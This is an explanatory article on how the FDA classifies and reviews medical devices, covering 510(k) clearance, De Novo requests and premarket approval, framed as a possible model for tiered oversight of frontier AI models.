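# The FDA's three medical device classes as a model for tiered oversight of frontier AI

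## How does the FDA sort medical devices into three classes, and what does the lowest class require?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, from elastic bandages to implanted pacemakers, under a law that puts every type of device into one of three classes. Higher classes carry more duties. Makers of the simplest devices mostly have to register, keep records and report harm. Makers of devices in the highest class must first show the agency, with evidence about the product itself, that it is reasonably safe and that it works.

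Officials and researchers have proposed that governments review the most capable AI systems before release, much as the FDA reviews medical products. Among the FDA's schemes, the device law is the one with graduated requirements, with light duties for most products and full review for a few, so it is the obvious one to study for designing AI oversight that varies with the system. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Laws that use the term define it by the amount of computation used in training, the developer's size or the model's capability. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

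### The 1976 law and its test

Until 1976, a company could generally sell a new medical device in the United States without showing it to the FDA first. In the early 1970s, the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, caused severe pelvic infections in many users, and some pacemakers and artificial heart valves failed. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on 28 May 1976. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, the law divided device types by the risks they posed and by how well controls after sale could manage those risks.

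The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* bases the legal test for each class on one standard, "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device". A device belongs in Class I if general controls are enough to provide that assurance. General controls are duties, such as registration and truthful labelling, that apply to all devices unless the FDA exempts them. A device also goes into Class I if there is too little information to tell whether general controls suffice, provided that its maker does not offer it for supporting life or for a use of substantial importance to health, and that it presents no potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

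A device belongs in Class II if general controls alone cannot make it reasonably safe and effective, but the FDA knows enough about it to write special controls, which are extra requirements specific to that type of device.

A Class III device must meet two conditions. First, there is too little information to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, would provide reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. Second, its maker offers it for supporting or sustaining life or for a use of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or it presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Such a device needs premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews the evidence for that specific device.

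A device's class depends on how dangerous it is, but also on whether anyone knows how to control the danger. The FDA's *General Controls for Medical Devices* says devices are classified by "the degree of difficulty in assuring their safety and effectiveness". A very dangerous device can therefore be in Class II if its hazards are well enough understood. The table in the FDA's *Reclassification* shows that in 2016 the agency moved external pacemaker pulse generators from Class III to Class II, along with the circuits that take over the work of the lungs or heart in long-term failure. A patient can die if either device stops working. The usual labels of low, moderate and high risk leave out how well the hazards are understood, and the bands in the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* overlap: low to moderate for Class I, moderate to high for Class II, and high for Class III. Applying the same test to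 a frontier model would mean assessing both how much damage it could do and how much is known about controlling it.

Under the U.S. Code, the FDA judges a device's safety and effectiveness for the people and conditions of use that its maker names, and weighs probable benefit against probable risk. The class therefore depends largely on the intended use, which is the purpose the maker states. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. Adding "for making incisions in the cornea" to the label creates a narrower indication, which can also affect the class.

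### Types, panels and shares

The FDA assigns a class to each generic type of device, and each product takes the class of its type. About 1,700 types cover more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to a 2018 FDA statement cited in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a report for Congress. The agency groups the types by medical specialty into 16 panels, such as cardiovascular and orthopedic.

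"Panel" also refers to the committees of outside experts that advised on the original sorting and still advise on changes. Congress required these committees to draw on medicine, engineering and the sciences, with non-voting members for consumers and for industry. They had to recommend Class III for any implant or life-supporting device unless they found approval unnecessary, in which case they had to give reasons. Their recommendations went to the FDA, which published a proposed rule, took comments and fixed the class. The committees examined the risk of each type of device. As the Institute of Medicine stressed, neither they nor the FDA assessed whether the individual devices already on sale were safe or worked.

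An FDA consumer page puts 47% of devices in Class I, 43% in Class II and 10% in Class III. Its examples include elastic bandages in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. The shares are old, since a copy of the page from September 2008 already had the 47%, but they are still roughly right for device types. The FDA elsewhere counts 572 exempt Class I types and says they make up 74% of the class, which implies about 770 Class I types, or about 45% of the 1,700 device types.

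The proportions differ when devices are counted by product code, the three-letter label that the FDA gives to each subtype within a type. *FDA Medical Device Product Codes* (Chen, 2026), an industry analysis, counted 7,075 codes, of which 51% are Class II, 34% Class I and 7.5% Class III, with the remainder unclassified or unknown. By either count, Class III, which needs full approval, makes up a tenth of the total or less.

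### What a Class I maker has to do

A device maker must register each establishment with the FDA within 30 days of starting production, and again every year between October and December. Sarata notes that foreign plants shipping to the United States must also register and name a US agent. Pharmacies, licensed practitioners and people who make devices only for research or teaching are exempt, and suppliers of raw materials generally are too. Chen puts the fee at $11,423 per facility for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and a small maker of bandages normally pays as much as a large maker of pacemakers.

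A company that registers must also list its devices. It files the name of every device it makes for sale, the activities that go into each one and the site where each activity takes place. For most devices, it also files the label, the package insert and a sample of other labelling. Once a year it reports new products, discontinued products and material changes. The FDA therefore knows who makes each device, and where, before a problem occurs.

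The manufacturer must also run a quality system, a documented way of making sure that products consistently meet their specifications. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has set the requirements for these systems. It adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and now specifically requires risk management. FDA inspectors inspect plants for compliance. The agency exempts certain device types from most of the regulation, but their manufacturers must still keep complaint files and general records.

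Under the labelling rules, a device counts as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect, or if it lacks adequate directions and warnings. It also counts as misbranded if it is dangerous to health when people use it as the label recommends, which lets the FDA act against a harmful product that it has never reviewed.

Manufacturers and importers must report harm. Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, a manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Other requirements cover removals and corrections, tracking of certain devices, and unique identification codes. Under limits set by Congress, the FDA may not impose unduly burdensome reporting requirements, must state its reason for requesting information, and cannot demand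 information that the company does not have. The Institute of Medicine found in 2011 that the available information on devices after sale was too limited to be a useful source on their safety and effectiveness. This weakness is especially serious for Class I, because its oversight relies almost wholly on information that emerges after sale.

The FDA's remedies for a dangerous device come in steps. It can order the company to notify doctors and users if the device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and there is no more practicable way to remove that risk. To order a repair, replacement or refund, the FDA must hold an informal hearing and find that the device fell short of the state of the art when it was designed and made, that negligent installation or use by others does not explain the risk, and that notification would not be enough. The FDA describes this procedure as complex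 and open to "much delay". It can also order a recall, seek a seizure or injunction in court, or ban a type of device. Companies carry out most recalls without an order.

The FDA also sorts recalls into three classes, but in the opposite order, with Class I the most serious. A Class I recall covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, a Class II recall covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, and a Class III recall covers products unlikely to cause any harm. A recall's class doesn't depend on the device's class, so a Class III pacemaker can be under a Class I recall, and calling this a "most serious recall" helps avoid confusion.

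### What registration does not do

The FDA does not judge whether a Class I product is safe before it goes on sale. Registration and listing are filings, and the agency does not weigh evidence about the device when it receives them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), registration "does not in any way denote approval" of an establishment or its products, and a company commits misbranding if it cites its registration number in a way that creates an impression of official approval.

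Companies have done so anyway. Imports of masks and other protective equipment surged in 2020, registrations rose with them, and more firms began showing buyers "registration certificates". The FDA does not issue such certificates, and in March 2021 it wrote to companies about the practice. A register of frontier AI developers would be open to the same misuse. It could give a government a list of who is building what, a way to receive reports of harm and an address to send orders to, but a developer's listing would not be evidence that anyone had tested its model.

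### Why most of Class I skips notification

The general controls formally include premarket notification. A company must send the FDA a 510(k) notification at least 90 days before selling a device, showing that it is substantially equivalent to one legally on the market. The FDA and Congress have exempted most Class I devices and some Class II devices from this requirement.

The FDA (1994) explained its reasoning in a rule that exempted 148 types of Class I device at once. It found that notifications for these devices were unnecessary to protect public health and that its staff could use the time better elsewhere. Three years later Congress dropped the requirement for most Class I types and some Class II types. The 21st Century Cures Act then required the FDA to keep looking for more types to exempt. The FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions* lists the exemptions that followed, with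 66 Class I product codes and 336 Class II codes in two notices of 2017, small numbers after that, and most recently 14 codes for toxicology tests on 6 October 2026.

The FDA gives conflicting figures for the exempt share of Class I devices, 74% on one page and 95% on its consumer page. The 95% figure dates from 2008 or earlier. The consumer page also wrongly calls these devices exempt "from the regulatory process", though it then says that their makers must register with the FDA and list their devices. The other general controls also still apply unless the regulation for that device type lifts them.

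An exemption from notification covers only devices with existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics of their type, so a manufacturer that changes an exempt product beyond those characteristics must notify the FDA. The general exemption also excludes Class I devices that are of substantial importance to health or pose a potential unreasonable risk. Although the scheme has a reputation for strictness because of its top class, most devices still enter the market without any prior review. The Institute of Medicine put their share at 67% in 2011, with about a third of devices entering through notification and 1% through premarket approval.

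### Special controls

For Class II, the FDA can add requirements that fit the hazards of one type of device, such as performance standards, surveillance after sale, patient registries, special labelling, guidelines and demands for particular data before marketing. In 1976 the only tool was performance standards, which might cover a device's construction, its components and the tests it had to pass, but Congress widened the list in 1990.

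The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), a digest that software compiles from public records, lists two recent orders that place kinds of software in Class II with special controls. One kind predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, and the other analyses images from a capsule camera that the patient swallows. The risks that the controls for the second are meant to address include algorithm failure and false positives. Both classifications date from December 2023, so the agency took nearly three years to write them into its regulations.

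Class II, the middle class, is weaker in practice than its legal test suggests. The test depends on the FDA knowing enough to write special controls, but in 2011 the Institute of Medicine found that the agency had issued neither performance standards nor special controls for the vast majority of Class II device types. Those devices reached the market because they were similar to older ones. Anyone who borrows the idea of a middle tier for AI should plan for the work of writing the controls, because a statute can create the tier long before an agency writes them.

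### New types and changes of class

Device types that were not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically start in Class III, without a rule or a hearing and "regardless of the risk they pose", according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. A harmless novelty therefore starts in the same class as a new artificial heart, and the maker of either device needs premarket approval to sell it while it remains in Class III.

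The maker of a device placed in Class III by default has three ways to get it out. It can show by 510(k) notification that the device is substantially equivalent to one that does not need approval. If the device is a new type with no such counterpart and is not risky enough for Class III, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place the type in Class I or II. It can also petition for reclassification, which the U.S. Code requires the FDA to decide on within 210 days of filing. Under this default, the company has to wait if nobody has yet worked out which controls a new kind of product needs. Class III therefore includes both devices that the FDA has judged to need approval and devices that nobody has judged yet.

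Older devices, by contrast, stayed on sale while the FDA classified them. The agency let some high-risk types from before 1976 continue to reach the market through notification until it either moved them to a lower class or required approval applications. In 2009, it started a programme to deal with the remaining types.

The FDA can also reclassify a device type, on its own initiative or in response to a petition, but only on the basis of new information. It publishes a proposed order with a summary of the scientific evidence, convenes the expert panel, considers public comments and then issues a final order. To move a type from Class III down to Class II, the agency must show that general and special controls together are sufficient, and to move one up to Class III, it must show that they are not. Until 2012, each change required a full rulemaking.

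From 2013 to 2025 the FDA recorded 43 reclassifications, 33 to a lower class and 10 to a higher one. That is about three a year, with none in 2022 or 2023. The upward count overstates the agency's readiness to tighten oversight, since four of the ten entries are types of blood lancet. The FDA continued to move devices down in 2026. *FDA reclassifies skin lesion diagnostic devices* (Alexander, 2026) reported in March that the agency had moved optical devices for detecting melanoma from Class III to Class II, with special controls.

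## How is a device cleared by comparison with an older one?

When the FDA moves a type of device from Class III to Class II, as it did with melanoma detectors, makers no longer need premarket approval and can usually file a 510(k) notification instead. In it, the maker compares the new device with one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, it clears the new device, which is then placed in the predicate's class and subject to the same requirements. The FDA reserves the word "approval" for Class III devices.

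### From notice to permission

The name comes from section 510(k) of the federal food and drug law, which requires only the 90 days' notice. According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress meant this as a stopgap, so that new devices could keep reaching the market while the FDA sorted existing ones into classes and reviewed the riskiest.

The duty to wait for an answer comes from another part of the law, which keeps a new device in Class III by default unless it is substantially equivalent to one that does not need approval. In 1990, Congress added a definition of substantial equivalence that codified the FDA's existing practice and required the agency to make its finding "by order". A maker that starts selling after 90 days without an answer is therefore selling an unapproved Class III device. The 90 days remain as a target for the agency, which has agreed, in return for user fees from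 industry, to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days of review time. Review time excludes the time the FDA spends waiting for the maker to answer questions.

### The sequence of decisions

The FDA first set out its reasoning as a flowchart in a 1986 memo, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, which grew out of an internal task force on criticism of the programme. The FDA's 2014 guidance, *The 510(k) Program*, redrew the chart to follow the 1990 definition more closely.

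| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to step 2 | Not equivalent |
| 2 | Do the two devices have the same intended use? | Go to step 3 | Not equivalent |
| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Equivalent | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Go to step 5a |
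| 5a | Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | Go to step 5b | Not equivalent |
| 5b | Do the data show equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

The consequences of a refusal depend on which step the device failed. A device that fails at step 1, 2 or 4 has no suitable predicate. It stays in Class III, and its maker must apply for premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, file a De Novo request. A device that fails at step 5 may well be equivalent, but its maker has not proved it. The maker can file a new 510(k) with better data. Before refusing a device for lack of proof, the FDA normally tells the maker what is missing and puts the submission on hold until the maker sends a complete reply.

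The FDA illustrates the whole sequence with an over-the-counter blood glucose meter. The maker's chosen predicate is a glucose meter legally sold for the same use, which settles steps 1 and 2. The maker has not shown that the two meters use the same technology, so the review goes on to step 4, where the FDA finds that the new meter raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Meters of this kind have a fairly high total error, so the test method matters at step 5a. The maker uses the same method as for the predicate, comparing the meter's readings with those of a well-validated laboratory instrument traceable to a recognised standard. At step 5b, the FDA compares the performance of the two meters and clears the new one if it performs as well as the old one.

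The laboratory instrument provides an independent measure of accuracy, but the new meter only has to perform as well as the old one. A mediocre new meter can therefore pass if the old one is also mediocre, unless special controls for that type of device set a stricter accuracy threshold.

### When a new purpose is a new intended use

At step 2, the FDA distinguishes between a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, and its indications for use, which are the diseases and patients it is for. A new device can have different indications from an older one but the same intended use. For example, one bone plate may be indicated for fractures in the middle of a long bone and another for fractures at its ends, but both are intended to hold a broken long bone in place.

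A new indication becomes a new intended use when it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not raise, or could make an existing issue significantly worse. The FDA's example is a surgical device it had cleared for ablating (destroying) heart tissue, which the maker then wanted to offer as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The device still ablated tissue, but the treatment required long lines of scarring in a maze-like pattern. This carried a greater risk of damaging the heart's signalling, and only a study of patients' outcomes could show whether the treatment worked. The maker therefore needed premarket approval.

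The FDA has to judge intended use from the maker's proposed labelling. If it sees a reasonable likelihood that people will use the device for something else, and that this could cause harm, it can clear the device with limitations. Outright refusals because of a new intended use are uncommon. In 2014, the agency said they made up about 10% of its findings of non-equivalence.

### When different technology raises different questions

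Makers rarely submit an exact copy of the predicate, so most of the technical argument is about step 4. The law counts a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features as different technology. Such a change rules out clearance only if it raises a significant concern that did not apply to the predicate.

Hospitals use biological indicators, which contain hardy bacterial spores, to check that a steriliser has worked. In the older kind, a colour change or a glow means that some bacteria have survived. One maker proposed a version with genetically engineered spores, which glowed because the added genes produced an enzyme. Bacteria with too few of the added genes could survive without glowing, and staff would then mistake a contaminated load for a sterile one. The older indicator had not raised this concern, so the FDA would find the new one not equivalent. It reached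 the same view when a laser for dissecting embryos was compared with a mechanical tool, because the laser's heat could harm the embryo in ways that a blade could not.

A knee implant with a new coating could still be compared with its predicate, the older implant. The new coating's chemistry was different, but the FDA asked whether the body would tolerate it and whether it would affect how the implant stayed fixed, and both questions also applied to the old coating.

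The outcome depends heavily on how broadly the reviewer words the question. "Is the coating safe for the body?" applies to almost any coating, whereas a question about one chemical's effects might apply only to the new one. The guidance has no rule for how broad the wording should be. The FDA said in 2014 that it rarely refused a device at step 4. It also seldom refused one for a new intended use, so most refusals presumably came from weak data or the lack of a valid predicate.

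### How much evidence the FDA asks for

The FDA asks for evidence in stages, starting with the kind that is cheapest to produce. It first considers whether a description of the materials and design is enough, which it seldom is. Next come bench tests of properties such as strength, sterility or software performance, and then animal or biocompatibility studies. The agency usually asks for data from patients only if these fall short. Since 1997, when the FDA asks about technological differences, the law has allowed it to request only the minimum information needed to support a finding of equivalence.

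In 2014, the FDA's main device review office was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10% of 510(k)s. That figure is old, but outsiders have had trouble producing a better one. The Institute of Medicine wanted to analyse what kinds of data 510(k)s contained, but found that the FDA's databases did not record this. The FDA has since drafted separate guidance on when a 510(k) may need clinical data, as part of a plan to strengthen and modernise the programme.

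### Volumes, times and fees

The FDA's device centre received 3,966 510(k)s in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, up from 3,554 the year before. These figures exclude submissions handled by accredited outside reviewers and come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), which covers the period to 30 June 2026.

The FDA found substantial equivalence in 96% of the 2025 submissions it had ruled on by that date. This overstates a maker's chances, because many submissions never get a ruling. The agency accepted 3,867 for review and cleared 3,234 of them, or 84%. It found 143 not equivalent, and 98 were still pending. Makers withdrew 229, and the FDA deleted another 157 because their makers failed to respond. Some makers probably withdraw because they expect a refusal, so the true failure rate lies between 4%, which counts only formal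 refusals, and about 14%, which also counts withdrawals and deletions.

Refusals also vary by specialty. The cardiovascular office found 13% of its 2025 cases not equivalent, and the radiology office 1%.

A decision on a 2025 submission took 141 days on average, about 76 of them with the FDA and 66 with the maker. A fifth of decisions came within 60 days, and a fifth took 237 days or more. The agency is meeting its own 90-day target, with 98% of the 2025 cases on time so far. It also shares a goal with industry for total time, which it missed for submissions from fiscal year 2024, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

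User fees pay for much of this work. The FDA collected a net $420 million in device fees in fiscal year 2025, and fees and public funds together paid for the equivalent of 2,048 full-time staff across all types of review. The law sets a total for each year's fee revenue, and the agency uses it to calculate the fee for each type of submission. According to the Federal Register (2025), the total for fiscal year 2026 was $366 million before adjustment for inflation. MedTech Dive reported that the device centre maintained its pace of reviews in 2025 despite the Trump administration's staff cuts, though it issued fewer policy documents.

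### How a cleared device becomes the next predicate

A predicate can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976 and does not need premarket approval, one that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that the FDA has found substantially equivalent to an older device. The last kind allows chains to form. Once the FDA clears the new glucose meter, another maker can cite it, and a third can cite that maker's device.

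Each review compares a device only with its predicate, so small differences that the FDA accepted one at a time can add up until the latest product has little in common with the original. This is called predicate drift. The FDA says that in a 510(k) it relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective. If the chain goes back to a device from before 1976, its confidence rests on a product that it may never have assessed individually.

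Chains can also merge, because a device can have more than one predicate. A maker of dialysis catheters may copy the outer section of one predicate and the tip of another, provided that both have the same intended use as the new device. The FDA does not allow a "split predicate", in which a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. At step 5a, though, a maker can use a test method from a device that would not qualify as a predicate. The maker of the coated knee implant did this when it relied on the methods for characterising the same coating on a hip implant.

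A company can cite any legally marketed Class I or Class II device, including a competitor's, although companies often choose a recent one. The law excludes devices that the FDA has taken off the market and those that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. It does not exclude devices that their makers withdrew voluntarily, which matters for the route's safety record.

A company that cites a competitor's device must describe its technology well enough for the FDA to compare the two, and the agency can also consult its own files. The public usually sees only a summary, which the maker writes and the FDA checks and posts online. Even the Institute of Medicine's committee, working at the FDA's request, could not see complete submissions because makers' proprietary information is protected.

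### When a change needs a new 510(k)

A maker can make some changes to a cleared device without going back to the FDA. Under Part 807 of the agency's regulations, it must file a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use or for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design, material, energy source or manufacturing process. The maker initially judges whether a change is that significant. If it decides the change isn't, it documents its reasons and continues selling the device.

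A new case colour for the glucose meter would not normally need a filing. New software that changes how the meter calculates blood sugar could need one, and the maker might then have to test it on patients. The FDA says bench tests of such a change may not be enough for glucose meters, pulse oximeters and blood pressure cuffs. Makers can also agree some changes with the FDA in advance, which matters most for devices that use AI.

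### How a De Novo request creates a new type

Before 1997, the maker of a device with no predicate generally needed premarket approval, even if the device posed only modest risk, unless the FDA reclassified it. In 1997, Congress created the De Novo route, but makers could use it only after filing a 510(k) and being refused. Since 2012, they have been able to apply directly.

A De Novo request must show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, would provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. As Sarata explains, a maker that proposes Class II has to draft the special controls and explain how they would provide that assurance. If the FDA grants the request, the device becomes the first of a new type and can serve as a predicate. Later makers, including competitors, can then file an ordinary 510(k), in which they must address the issues that the special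 controls cover.

Few makers use the De Novo route. The FDA received 96 De Novo requests in fiscal year 2023, 78 in 2024 and 68 in 2025, compared with thousands of 510(k)s each year. It granted 66 (43%) of the 155 requests it accepted from 2023 and 2024, and about a third were withdrawn by their makers or deleted by the FDA. The law gives the agency 120 days to decide, but the 2025 requests decided so far took 278 days on average, counting both the FDA's time and the makers'.

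De Novo requests are especially common for software and genetic tests, because these often have no predicate. The company 23andMe pioneered tests that tell consumers about their genetic risk of certain diseases. The FDA put these tests in Class II, with special controls that are mostly detailed labelling requirements, and in certain cases it exempts them from 510(k) notification.

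## What does full premarket approval require?

If a new device has no suitable predicate and is too risky for the De Novo route, its maker must file a premarket approval application (PMA). The FDA's *PMA Approvals* calls an approved PMA "in effect, a private license". The approval covers one company's device, so a competitor with a similar product normally needs its own.

### Permission to test on people

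Suppose a company develops a new kind of heart valve. The FDA will want results from patients, but the company may not ordinarily distribute an unapproved Class III device. An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets doctors use the valve in a study, under conditions set out in Part 812 of the FDA's regulations. During the study, the company may not promote the valve as safe or effective, or charge more than it needs to recover its costs.

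The conditions depend on whether the study poses a significant risk. It does if the device could seriously harm participants, whether it is an implant, supports life, is of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, or is some other kind of device. The heart valve clearly qualifies, so the company needs consent from the FDA, which has 30 days to object after it receives the application, and from an institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in research.

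Other studies, such as most trials of daily-wear contact lenses, need only the board's approval. The company first judges that the risk is not significant and explains its reasons to the board. If the board agrees, the study counts as having an approved IDE, and the company doesn't have to apply to the FDA. It must still obtain informed consent, monitor the study, keep records and report unexpected harm. If the board disagrees, the company must tell the FDA, which makes the final decision. If the company and the local board both underestimate the risk, the FDA may never learn of the study.

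Testing usually starts with an early feasibility study, which generally begins with fewer than ten patients and looks for basic problems with the design. A larger, pivotal study then supplies the main evidence for approval. Since 2012, the law has barred the FDA from refusing an IDE on the ground that the study may not support approval, so an IDE does not mean that the agency considers the study good enough for that purpose. A company that wants more certainty can ask for a meeting at which the FDA determines what kind of evidence the company will need to show that the device works. The agency must put its answer in writing within 30 days and is bound by it unless that would be contrary to public health.

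### What counts as evidence

A company can submit any evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". According to the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, this includes well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. It excludes isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions, and reports without enough detail for scientific evaluation. Qualified experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from the evidence as a whole that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective.

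A device is safe enough if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that it poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A device is effective if it gives "clinically significant results" in a "significant portion" of the patients it is meant for. The regulation doesn't put a number on either of those quoted phrases, so much depends on the reviewers' judgement.

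The standard for effectiveness is stricter in one respect. The evidence must consist principally of well-controlled investigations, which compare results with a control and take steps to minimise bias. The FDA recognises four kinds of comparison:

- no treatment, where researchers can measure the result objectively and a placebo effect is negligible
- an inactive device used in similar conditions, where patients might improve simply because they expect to
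- an existing treatment, where withholding care would be wrong
- past patients, where the course of the disease is well known and predictable

The maker of the heart valve could hardly leave patients with failing valves untreated, so it would probably compare its valve with one already in use. It might instead compare its results with records of earlier patients, but then better surgery or healthier patients could explain some of the improvement. The regulation allows comparisons with past records, so full approval does not always require a randomised trial.

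The company must analyse the results against the study's criteria for success and failure, and account for missing data, departures from the plan and participants who dropped out. It must also show how the data support each indication it wants on the label. The FDA can accept an application based entirely on foreign studies if the results apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the agency can rely on the data, after inspecting the site if necessary.

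### From filing to decision

The FDA's *PMA Review Process* divides the review into four stages. Staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review, and must tell the company within 45 days whether they have filed it. Reviewers then examine the science and the manufacturing information in depth. If they find gaps, they send the company a letter listing them. Significant new data in the company's response can extend the review by up to 180 days.

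The third stage, a public meeting of outside experts, is now rare. The FDA generally takes the first devices of a kind to an advisory panel, and stops doing so once it understands the main issues and knows how to assess them. Four of the 73 applications filed from fiscal year 2023 went to a panel, as did three of 67 from 2024 and none of 86 from 2025. These figures, from the FDA's August 2026 performance data, also include applications for the largest kind of change to an approved device. The panel recommends a decision, but the FDA can disagree.

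Meanwhile, inspectors may visit the factory, because a trial shows only how well the tested valves worked, and the company has to be able to make thousands more to the same specification. Other inspectors audit the study, visiting sites and copying records to check the data and whether participants were protected. The FDA can deny approval if the company refuses an inspection, makes a false statement of material fact, or relies on an essential laboratory study that broke the rules of good practice.

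In the last stage, the FDA approves the device, denies approval, or sends one of two kinds of letter. An "approvable" letter means the agency expects to approve the device if the company supplies certain information or accepts certain conditions. A "not approvable" letter lists more serious deficiencies. After either letter, the company can amend the application, withdraw it, or treat the letter as a denial and ask for a review. When the FDA approves a device, it publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, including any adverse effects.

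Approval comes with conditions. Every company must file annual reports and seek permission for certain later changes. The FDA may also restrict who can prescribe the device, require training for its users, or order a study after approval. Such a study can follow the heart valve's recipients for years, which helps detect harms too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. The FDA can withdraw approval if the company fails to meet one of these conditions.

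### Volumes, fees and times

The table compares PMAs with 510(k)s. The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, and the review times are for submissions from fiscal year 2023, the latest year for which the agency has decided every PMA it accepted for substantive review.

| | PMA | 510(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Received, fiscal year 2025 | 88 | 3,966 |
| Standard fee, fiscal year 2027 | $636,732 | $28,653 |
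| Small-business fee, fiscal year 2027 | $159,183 | $7,163 |
| Period set by law | 180 days | 90 days |
| Average time with the FDA | 169 days | 75 days |
| Average total time to decision | 298 days | 141 days |

The PMA times exclude the four applications that went to a panel. Those applications took 409 days on average. The standard PMA fee is 22 times the 510(k) fee, but a clinical trial can cost far more than either fee.

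The FDA usually decides just before its deadline. Most 2023 applications without a panel took between 171 and 180 days of FDA time. But a "decision" here can be an approvable letter, a not approvable letter or a withdrawal, so the agency can meet its target by sending the company a list of faults. It sent not approvable letters for 14 of the 73 applications from 2023, or 19%, and some of those devices may still be approved. Total time on that year's PMAs averaged 302 days, which missed the 290-day goal the FDA shares with industry.

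Actual approval takes longer. Analysts at BTIG, an investment bank, estimated that devices approved in the first half of 2026 had taken 599 days on average, up from about 402 the year before, according to MedTech Dive. Only 23 devices won approval in those six months, and a few very slow cases raised the average. Earlier averages also varied widely. Drugwatch's *Premarket Approval*, a page on a consumer website, gives an average time to a decision of 432 days in 2013 and 262 in 2014.

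### Changing an approved device

A company that improves its heart valve can file a supplement to its PMA instead of starting again. In the supplement, the company asks the FDA to approve the change and relies on the original evidence for everything that stays the same.

The type of supplement depends on the change. A panel-track supplement covers a new indication, or a significant change in design or performance, for which the FDA needs substantial clinical data. Despite the name, most do not go to an advisory panel. A 180-day supplement covers other significant changes, for example to materials, software or design. A real-time supplement covers minor changes that the company and the FDA can review together in a meeting. Companies can make some manufacturing changes after giving 30 days' notice, and can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the new wording.

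Supplements are also cheaper than a new application. In fiscal year 2027, the fee is $509,386 for a panel-track supplement and $95,510 for a 180-day supplement, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. So a company has good reason to present a new model as a change to an old one.

Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) measured how often this happens, in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*, a study in the medical journal JAMA. They searched the FDA's database for every pacemaker, implantable defibrillator and cardiac resynchronisation device approved from 1979 to 2012, and found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements. The median original approval had 50 supplements, and companies typically kept an approval active through supplements for 15 years.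 About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design.

The researchers then checked the 180-day supplements approved from 2010 to 2012 and found that only 15 of 64 (23%) included new clinical data. Many later versions therefore reached patients based on laboratory tests and a trial of an earlier model. This is reasonable for some changes, since a bench test can show whether a new battery lasts as long as the old one. It is riskier for a part whose failures appear only after years of movement inside the body. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, won approval through a supplement in 2004 without a human trial. The company stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires were prone to fracture, which could cause needless shocks or stop the defibrillator from delivering a necessary one.

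Supplements still far outnumber originals. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted about 41 original approvals and 2,210 approved supplements in 2025. Most of the supplements were probably for small changes, since the FDA received only 491 of the 180-day and real-time types in fiscal year 2025. But a series of supplements can make a device very different from the version tested in the original trial, much as a chain of 510(k)s can. Unlike a 510(k) chain, a PMA series starts with a device whose own safety and effectiveness the FDA has reviewed, and it stays under the same approval.

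### What approval does in court

The 1976 device law also bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. Patients who sue over an injury usually rely on state law. Under Supreme Court rulings, whether this clause blocks their claims depends largely on how the device reached the market.

Lora Lohr received a Medtronic pacemaker in 1987. It failed in 1990, apparently because of a defect in its wire, and she needed emergency surgery. Pacemakers were in Class III, but the FDA was still clearing that older type through 510(k)s. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let her claims over design, manufacturing and labelling go ahead. It reasoned that the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older one without requiring a particular design. The agency's manufacturing and labelling rules applied to devices in general, so they did not displace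 state law either. The Court noted that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a PMA. It left open whether a device-specific FDA requirement could block a claim, but most claims over cleared devices survived.

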